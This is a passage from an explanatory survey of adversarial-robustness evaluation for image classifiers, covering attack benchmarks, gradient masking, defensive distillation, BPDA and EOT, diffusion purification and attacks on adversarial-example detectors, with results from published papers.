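No attack reached 100% on average, so different attacks did best on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore combined minimum-norm attacks. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the combined score most per added query. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the largest combination, which is allowed 12,000 forward and backward passes, with AutoAttack on those 13 models at the standard budgets.

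| Norm | Models where it did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | AutoAttack's passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

Under ℓ2, the gain was largest on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. Even the smallest combination, with 4,000 passes, reduced it to 16.8%. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defence papers use, AutoAttack did slightly better with about half the passes or fewer. On whole curves, though, the combinations beat or matched AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞. But Scionis and colleagues had chosen the combinations to score well on whole curves, while AutoAttack is designed for a single budget.

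The gap of 0.2 points under ℓ∞ suggests that a good minimum-norm attack is about as strong as a good fixed-budget one. However, all the attacks in the pool need gradients, so the combinations can't replace AutoAttack for a model whose gradients are misleading. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't need them.

### Which attackers belong in the same ranking?

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran almost every attack in targeted and untargeted form, under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, giving 14,950 combinations of attack, setting and target model. They measured query attacks by success rate and by the average and median number of queries, and transfer attacks by the average success rate across all target models.

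The best query attacks all used a surrogate. CISA, which uses one to approximate the target's gradient, was the best label-only attack in all four settings, with the highest success rate and the fewest queries. MCG was the best score-based attack, closely followed by P-RGF, both of which use surrogates. Among attacks that search at random without a surrogate, Square Attack was the best score-based attack and RayS was the best label-only one.

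Better results for MCG than for Square Attack don't show that MCG is the better algorithm, because an attacker using MCG has a surrogate model (one that resembles the target), while one using Square Attack may not. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that papers often make this kind of comparison. It sorted attacks by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target, what each query returns, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and how much of it the attacker has. Some papers gave their new attack more knowledge than the attacks they compared it with. When Suya and colleagues gave surrogate models to an attack that had lost such a comparison, the paper's claim to have beaten it no longer held.

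Comparisons can also mislead by leaving out attacks that need less information. An attacker who can see a score can also see the label, so attacks that use only the label should be included. Many commercial services return scores for only the most likely classes, yet Suya and colleagues found just one published attack designed for this setting, a version of NES. They adapted Square Attack to use only the top class and its score, and it easily beat NES in targeted tests with up to 100,000 queries. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than the adapted Square Attack most of the time.

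Zheng and colleagues partly avoid the problem by naming a winner in each category as well as an overall winner. The category results are the fairer guide for choosing an attack, because they separate attackers who have surrogate models from those who don't.

### Do newer transfer attacks work better?

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in February 2026 and ran most kinds from a ResNet-50 surrogate on the same 13 models and defences. Some newer attacks did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step with gradients from nearby images, had an average success rate of 52.7%. Two later attacks in the same family, AdaMSI-FGM and AI-FGTM, averaged 39.9% and 36.3%, and AI-FGTM was also below plain momentum, which averaged 38.3%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. For example, some papers tested attacks that transform the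 image but compared them only with attacks that don't.

Attacks have still improved. OPS, the best attack from a single undefended ResNet-50, averaged 91.2%. It applies random transformations and perturbations to the image while calculating the gradient. Zheng and colleagues had also found a clear upward trend from the earliest attacks to those of 2023.

The two benchmarks rank two of the attacks differently, however. Zheng and colleagues named SIA, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, as the best untargeted transfer attack, ahead of DRA, which retrains the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' results, DRA had an average success rate of 86.4% and SIA 71.1%. The choice of target models may partly explain the difference. DRA led by only 7 points (88% to 81%) on the seven undefended models other than the surrogate, but by about 30 (82% to 52%) on the five defences.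 Defended models made up more than a third of Wang and colleagues' targets, but only three of the 17 ImageNet targets in BlackboxBench.

Even whether a basic technique helps can depend on the set-up. Dong and colleagues found that momentum and random resizing improved transfer on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and suggested that attacks overfit the surrogate more easily on large images. But they also used different surrogates, an undefended network on ImageNet and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. *The Scissors Effect* reported that resizing can make transfer worse when the surrogate is robust, so the choice of surrogate may explain the difference just as well as image size.

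Some of the averages are also inflated, because Wang and colleagues count the surrogate, on which almost every attack succeeds, as one of the 13 targets. Plain repeated gradient steps average 27.7% with the surrogate included and 21.7% without it. The effect is larger for attacks on several surrogates at once. The basic version, which attacks four networks together, averages 66.8% over all 13 targets but 52.2% over the nine that aren't surrogates. That is still nearly double the 27.7% that the momentum attack achieves on the same nine using ResNet-50 alone.

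The success rates also include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. All the gradient-based attacks, including one-step FGSM, had success rates between 39% and 50% on the adversarially trained target, and such images probably account for much of that.

Wang and colleagues' numbers don't entirely match their conclusion that image-transforming attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform untargeted ones adapted to the task. The four designed for targeted use averaged between 8.7% and 41.3%, while the five adapted ones averaged between 17.6% and 56.6%.

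### Equal steps are not equal effort

Wang and colleagues gave every untargeted attack ten steps. The ordinary momentum attack calculates one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM calculates extra ones at points around the image, so it uses much more computation. AI-FGTM also calculates only one gradient per step, which may explain some of its 16-point deficit. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation attacks use, but they don't correct for it in their own tables.

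Suya and colleagues argue that transfer attacks should be compared using equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. An attacker preparing images on their own computer cares how likely the attack is to succeed before a deadline, not how many steps it takes. When they compared attacks this way, some faster attacks had time for more steps and had higher success rates.

The cap in AttackBench solves most of this problem for white-box attacks, since it counts every pass through the model, including those used for restarts or for choosing the attack's settings. Cinà and colleagues also report running times, which can differ between attacks that make the same number of passes. On ImageNet under ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 98% and a minimum-norm attack called PDPGD scored 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took about three times as long.

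Giving every attack the same cap can also be unfair. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally runs for far more than 2,000 passes, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search into that cap. Its low score under ℓ∞ therefore shows how it performs when passes are limited, and is little evidence of how well it works for an attacker who can run it longer.

### Tuning, targets and file formats

Researchers who propose a new attack usually spend weeks adjusting its settings, then run older attacks with their defaults. Benchmarks remove that advantage mainly by leaving every attack untuned. Cinà and colleagues used each implementation's defaults, which treats all attacks the same way but favours those whose defaults happen to suit the test. Only Scionis and colleagues chose settings on one group of models and tested them on another. On average, their combinations scored less than 0.4 points lower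 on the new models.

Newer benchmarks do more to avoid easy targets. Suya and colleagues complained that papers rarely test attacks in hard settings, and all 30 models in *Adversarial Frontiers* have some kind of adversarial training. BlackboxBench also includes adversarially trained models, but its summary charts show results only for ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues found that ResNet-50 is less resistant to query-based attacks than newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers. The choice of images seems to matter less, since the results hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues repeated tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

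Researchers can prepare their images and models differently in ways that a results table won't show. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a popular software package, has replaced the weights of its ResNet models with more robust ones, so two papers that both report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different weights. Some researchers also test perturbed images before saving them, while the pixel values are still fractions. An image file stores whole numbers, so saving rounds the perturbation, and saving as a JPEG alters it further. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the saved images instead.

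Image size also affects ℓ2 distances, since the same small change to every pixel adds up to a larger distance on a larger image. Dong and colleagues used ImageNet models with different input sizes, so they divided each ℓ2 distance by the square root of the number of input values.

The surrogates in all of the benchmarks are too similar to their targets. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use many different network designs, which helps because an attack's success can depend heavily on the target's design. The momentum attack, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images, about four times its rate against a vision transformer. But the surrogates and targets in these tests still learned the same task from the same public datasets. Suya and colleagues point out that a real attacker can usually collect plenty of roughly similar pictures but can't sample from a company's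 private training data, and that transfer attacks do much worse when the two datasets have little in common. They found no published attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case.

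## Why can a gradient attack fail against a model that is not robust?

A gradient attack fails if the gradient of the loss is zero, wrong or random, so the model's measured robust accuracy stays high even if adversarial examples exist nearby. This fault is called gradient masking, and researchers have repeatedly mistaken it for robustness. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, is the simplest example.

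### Defensive distillation

Distillation means training one network on the outputs of another. Engineers first used it to make networks smaller. A small network learns from the probabilities a large one assigns to each class, which carry more information than a single label. For a badly written 7, the large network might assign 60% to "7" and 40% to "1".

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence. They made both networks the same size and used a setting called the temperature, $T$, by which the softmax divides every logit:

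$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Both networks train at the same high temperature, and the second one then classifies new images at $T = 1$. The aim was to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the image.

It seemed to work very well. The researchers tried to give each test image each of the nine wrong labels by changing at most 112 pixel values. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The gradients also became tiny. The average gradient entry was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

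A gradient that small gives the attacker no direction to follow, but it doesn't mean that the image is far from a wrong label. Papernot and colleagues had shown mathematically that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient if the logits stay the same, but training at a higher temperature changes the logits. To give the right class a high probability despite the division by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the large logits remain, and the gradient usually rounds to zero, as it did for the earlier cat picture with its logits multiplied by 100.

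Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 again before calculating the gradient. Rescaling leaves every label unchanged, so images that fool the rescaled model also fool the real one. With two other small changes to the attack, they reached the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on MNIST, altering 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so we can't conclude that distillation makes a network weaker, but it hadn't made the network much stronger.

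Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes this as almost no added value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, but 0.60 is still a typical change of less than 3 steps out of 255 per pixel value. Rounding may not be the only reason gradient attacks fail, because FGSM kept failing against distilled networks even after the division, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

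### Seven of nine defences at one conference

A single broken defence might be bad luck, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) checked how common the problem was among papers accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers counted 13 defence papers and examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out, for example, a paper that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its authors didn't regard as a defence. The conference had chosen the papers, so the researchers couldn't just pick easy targets.

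Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the way someone designed the defence. They divide the causes into three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
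- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, in which each stage multiplies the gradient by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, 100 stages shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size. With a factor of 1.1, they make it almost 14,000 times larger.

The table compares each paper's reported accuracy under attack with the accuracy under the new attacks. The perturbation budgets differ between rows. Dashes mark the detector and a defence originally tested only with one-step attacks.

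| Defence | Dataset | Main fault | Reported | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | – | 0% |
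| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | over 95% | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 16% | 15% |

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the robustness claims for both held up. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

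### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest of five levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Both 0.60 and 0.61 become 0.50, so a tiny change to the pixel makes no difference to the classifier. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD's steps don't change the image.

The attacker can still change the classifier's input a lot. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, they can raise the value from 0.60, which rounds to 0.50, to 0.631, which rounds to 0.75. The classifier's input then changes by 0.25, about eight times the budget.

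Athalye and colleagues find such changes with backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. On the forward pass, the attacker runs the real defence, so the classifier gets the rounded image and gives its true answer. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. Write $g$ for the defence and $f$ for the loss of the classifier behind it. At an image $\hat{x}$, the approximation is

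$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

The attacker calculates the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. If the gradient for this pixel is positive, PGD with steps of 2/255 moves the value from 0.600 to 0.608, 0.616 and 0.624. All four values round to 0.50, so the classifier receives the same input for this pixel each time. The fourth step reaches 0.631, which rounds to 0.75.

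If the pixel values are evenly spread, the attacker can push only about one in eight pixels across a threshold in the desired direction. But each of those pixels changes by 0.25, so the average change is still about 0.031, the same as without the defence. The rounding therefore gives almost no protection to a linear classifier with many inputs.

In the 2018 study, the identity function was a good enough stand-in to break JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. Thermometer encoding needed a different stand-in because it turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jumps from 0 to 1 with gradual ramps.

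BPDA can also bypass a long computation, such as the one in PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating network to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper ruled out an attack on the whole system, partly because the gradient vanished on its way back through this computation. With BPDA, the gradient doesn't have to go through it.

In BPDA, the attacker must keep the real defence on the forward pass and use the differentiable stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on both passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times weaker. BPDA also often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

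Defense-GAN resisted attack partly because it works imperfectly. It uses gradient descent to find the closest image that an image generator can produce, then replaces the input with that image. Athalye and colleagues first searched directly among the generator's possible outputs, so that the gradient passed through the generator only once. They always found an adversarial example, with an average change about 1.4 times as large as for an undefended network. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. The actual search is imperfect and altered the images, which spoiled the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images, the only partial break in the study.

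### Expectation over transformation

A random defence poses a different problem, because the attacker can't predict its next choice even when they know how it chooses. One of the ImageNet defences enlarges each picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it to 331 with a border of random width. A perturbation that works for one size and position may fail for the next.

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, looks for a perturbation that works on average. Write $t$ for one random version of the defence. The gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $k$ random draws:

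$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)) .$$

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.2, but individual draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw is almost useless, and averaging $k$ draws divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the attacker gets the sign right this often:

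| Draws | Noise left | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 99.8% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 forward and backward passes per image. Fewer draws may be enough, because errors from different steps partly cancel, as they do in the NES query attack.

Ten draws per step were enough to break stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The original paper had tested it only with a single-step attack that used the gradient from one draw. The paper on the resizing defence had tested an attack on a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and called a larger attack "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations from the smaller attack had overfitted to that set. With EOT, the defended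 model gave every image the attacker's chosen label, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong 10 times out of 10.

Some of the input transformations were both random and non-differentiable, so the attack used BPDA for the backward pass and averaged the results over several draws.

### Defences that compute at test time

BPDA needs a good differentiable approximation of the defence, and EOT needs enough random samples. Some later defences make both difficult by running a small optimisation on every new image, either to clean it or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found that all nine were less robust than their papers had reported. These are six of the nine, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. "Classifier alone" is the robust accuracy of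 the same classifier without the defence.

| Defence | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (denoising) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF (stabilised network) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
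| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |

ADP adds random noise to the image, removes noise in ten steps, and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs. The original evaluation used BPDA with the identity, which wasn't necessary because the denoising consists of ordinary network passes, so an attacker can calculate its gradient directly. Croce and colleagues did this and halved the reported accuracy with only ten steps of Auto-PGD, using 200 draws per step.

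Self-supervised purification cleans an image by adjusting it so that the classifier's answers to two altered copies agree. To attack this defence, the researchers kept BPDA but improved the stand-in. They averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final cleaned images, rather than using only the final one, so that every stage moved towards a wrong label.

The anti-adversary defence changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't correct a wrong label, so it can't make the classifier more robust. It only flattens the loss, which hinders gradient attacks and query attacks that use scores. The RayS attack uses only labels, and with 10,000 queries per image it reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

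Some of the original tests of SODEF and contrastive purification ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. The classifiers were already fairly robust, so many of the "attacked" images were clean. On 1,000 test images, SODEF had 60.9% accuracy under this kind of transfer. When Croce and colleagues used Auto-PGD instead and transferred its failed attempts too, accuracy fell to 52.2%. The original SODEF tests also included AutoAttack run directly on the full defence. For contrastive purification, the reported 63.83% accuracy came from Carlini and Wagner's attack, also run only on the classifier. An attack on the full defence, using BPDA and EOT with 16 draws, left 58.4% accuracy.

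Four of the nine defences made an already robust classifier slightly worse. ADP improved its underlying classifier, which had no robustness. But its 33.7% robust accuracy is far below what adversarial training alone can achieve, and each prediction takes 176 times as long.

### Diffusion purification

Later in 2022, a stronger type of purification seemed to revive the idea. Diffusion models, used for generating images, learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their defence, DiffPure, has two stages. It first mixes the image with random noise $\eta$:

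$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta ,$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

In DiffPure, the noise should drown out the perturbation, while the diffusion model restores a natural-looking picture. With too little noise, the perturbation survives, and with too much, the model may restore a picture of something else. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as the noise increases. This supports the approach but doesn't guarantee that the distributions are close enough at DiffPure's noise level. The defence doesn't require retraining the classifier or assuming a particular type of attack. Under AutoAttack, it beat the best adversarially trained models by up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68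 on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the difficulty of attacking DiffPure to vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness and memory use. An ordinary gradient calculation stores the results of every denoising step, which may take more memory than a graphics processor has. BPDA avoids storing them by treating the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass, but this is a poor approximation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes to a clean image, whereas JPEG compression and simple blurring leave it nearly unchanged.

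Nie and colleagues knew that they needed to test their defence with full gradients. They used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the gradient without storing all the steps. The result is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, made adversarial examples using a shorter version of the diffusion process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. They could calculate the gradient of this version directly, and they then tested the images on the full defence. The gradient is only approximate, but the shorter process is much more like the defence than the identity is. *ADBM* (2024) later calculated the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Both papers used PGD with 200 steps and 20 random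 draws per step. All the figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| Gradient used by the attack | Attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stand-in | BPDA | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| Shorter process | AutoAttack | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| Shorter process | PGD with EOT | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| Full gradient | PGD with EOT | 45.83% or 41.21% | *ADBM* |

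The two figures in the last row are for different ways of running the denoising steps. Both are close to the 46.84% from the shorter process, so the approximation seems to have weakened the attack only slightly. The choice of attack also mattered. With the same kind of gradient, accuracy was nearly 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

Other purifiers did even worse. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, which uses a different kind of purifying network, fell from 47.18% to zero. Lee and Kim measured 33.48% for ADP, almost exactly what Croce and colleagues had found.

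Much of the robustness that remains may come from the defence's randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the defence's random draws in advance, and concluded that the purifiers avoid attacks mainly through randomness and are poor at removing perturbations. Real attackers wouldn't know the draws, so they would succeed less often than this test suggests. But the finding casts doubt on the original explanation, that noise masks the perturbation and the diffusion model then restores the clean image.

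Randomness may not protect these defences either. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attacks had miscalculated gradients through the diffusion process. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that they also criticised tests that purify each image only once. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the defences failed, even those that purify an image several times and take a majority vote.

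DiffBreak also includes an attack that changes broad patterns in the image, which are harder for a denoiser to remove than fine detail. *TARO* (2026) ran it with 20 draws per step on two purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, and both had 0.0% robust accuracy. The attack limits how different the image looks to a person, not the largest change to a pixel value, so these results aren't directly comparable with the figures at 8/255. *TARO* reports that its own purifier was substantially more robust, but this is weaker evidence than the two zeros because the attack was designed for earlier purifiers.

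### A new claim about reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) reports a defence that changes only how the classifier learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Here the classifier guesses a label and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Half the time, it picks a label completely at random.

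The main result is for a small CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy under PGD was 5% after ordinary training and 56% after reinforcement learning. Clean accuracy fell by only about two points. The ℓ2 budget was 7.0, which is 14 times the usual one and allows a typical change of about 32 out of 255 per pixel value. At that budget, a good attack should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero, so even the 5% suggests that PGD wasn't working very well.

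Zou and colleagues also measured the gradients during the attack. In the ordinary network, each step's gradient pointed in much the same direction as the last, with a cosine of about 0.8. After reinforcement learning, the cosine was about −0.2, and the gradients were roughly a sixth as large. This explains why PGD failed, but it isn't evidence of robustness, because a masked model would give the same measurements. The fault doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds from 2018, because the network learned its bad gradients in training, without anyone designing it to have them.

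Only tests that don't depend on the model's own gradients could provide evidence against masking. The most informative was the transfer attack, which used PGD images made on the ordinary network. The reinforcement-learning model classified only 8.29% of them correctly, so adversarial examples existed that PGD had failed to find when run on the model itself. A white-box attacker could use the same images, so the model's true robust accuracy at this perturbation budget is at most 8.29%.

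Square Attack doesn't use gradients either. After all of AutoAttack's attacks, including Square, the two networks had 11.6% and 11.96% accuracy. The scores never rise from one attack to the next, which suggests that each attack ran only on images where the earlier ones had failed. If so, the final accuracies don't show how well Square Attack works alone. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had already removed most of the advantage, leaving accuracies of 15.42% and 16.71%.

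Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough and recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combined model beat ordinary adversarial training in every part of AutoAttack, with a final accuracy of 32.41% compared with 19.55%. This result looks more like real robustness, but the model's gradients are still partly masked. It classified 46.91% of images correctly when PGD used its own gradients, but only 22.56% when the adversarial images came from the ordinary adversarially trained network.

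That second network kept only 5.74% accuracy under PGD on its own gradients, so the combined model still seems more robust. But the comparison favours the combined model, because the attacker had useful gradients for the second network and had to use adversarial images made on another model to attack the combined one. A long Square Attack run on its own, or transfer from several different surrogates, would be a fairer test of how much of the difference is real.

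## How is an attack fitted to a particular defence?

As well as repairing bad gradients, an attacker has to choose a goal that fits the defence. Some defences, for example, run a detector beside the classifier to reject images that look tampered with. The attacker then needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against up to three attackers each. The first attacker didn't know the detector existed and attacked only the classifier. The second knew the type of detector and how its developers had trained it, but not its weights, so it trained a copy to attack. The third had full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector.

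Six of the ten did much worse than their papers reported, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them, because the papers had relied on weak attacks. One detector was a small network that took the classifier's hidden-layer activations as input. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from their own minimum-norm attack and also rejected 28% of clean images.

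All ten detectors failed against the attacker with full knowledge. The table gives the average ℓ2 change a targeted attack needed with no detector and with some of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
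| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The changes in the fourth and fifth rows are large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the changes were invisible in every attack. The attacker who trained a copy did nearly as well in most cases. Against the extra-class detector, 98% of that attacker's images transferred, with only 4% more distortion than against an undefended model.

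One detector measured the least important directions of variation in the data. It worked on MNIST because of a feature of the dataset that has little to do with adversarial examples. Nearly all MNIST digits have a plain black border, so those directions mostly describe border pixels, which ordinary attacks change slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by not changing the image along those directions. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between clean and adversarial images that the detector could measure.

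### Two goals in one objective

To attack a detector, Carlini and Wagner extended their minimum-norm attack. Write $s$ for the detector's score, $\tau$ for the score above which it rejects an image, and $t$ for the label the attacker wants. In general form, the attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\left[\max\left(\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t,\,0\right) + \max\left(s(x')-\tau,\,0\right)\right].$$

The first term in the square brackets comes from the original attack. The second works the same way and reaches zero when the detector accepts the image.

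Many papers leave out the cut-offs at zero and minimise a plain weighted sum, the classifier's term plus λ times the detector's. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that this leads to "perturbation waste", in which the attack uses its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met. Suppose an attacker can reach three images. For each image, the "gap" is the lead of the best other class over the target class, and the "excess" is the detector's score minus its threshold. The attack succeeds only if both are negative.

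| Image | Gap | Excess | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.55 |
| C | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.85 |

Only B fools both models. With λ = 1, A has the lowest sum, but the classifier doesn't give it the target label. With λ = 0.1, C has the lowest sum, but the detector rejects it. No weight gives B the lowest sum, because B's sum is lower than A's only if λ is below about 0.29 and lower than C's only if λ is above 0.75. With the cut-offs, B's total is zero and the other two are positive, whatever the weight.

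Cut-offs don't remove every conflict. The change that lowers one term may raise the other, so the attack keeps undoing its own progress. Bryniarski and colleagues work on one model at a time, and remove from each step the part that would affect the other model. If $u$ is the direction that helps against the classifier and $v$ the direction that helps against the detector, the attack moves along

$$u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v .$$

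For example, if $u$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (0, −5), the attack moves along (3, 0). To a first approximation, this step does not change the detector's score. The method broke all four published detectors it was tested on. One of them, Honeypot, deliberately plants weaknesses in the classifier so that attacks exploit them and leave a recognisable trace. The Honeypot paper had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The new attack always succeeded with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images.

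The two terms also need similar scales. The random switch-off detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack. The detector's score came from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. They then dropped that score from the objective, fixed several random versions of the network, and looked for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. Such an image causes little disagreement between the versions, so the detector accepts it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

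### Is detection easier than classification?

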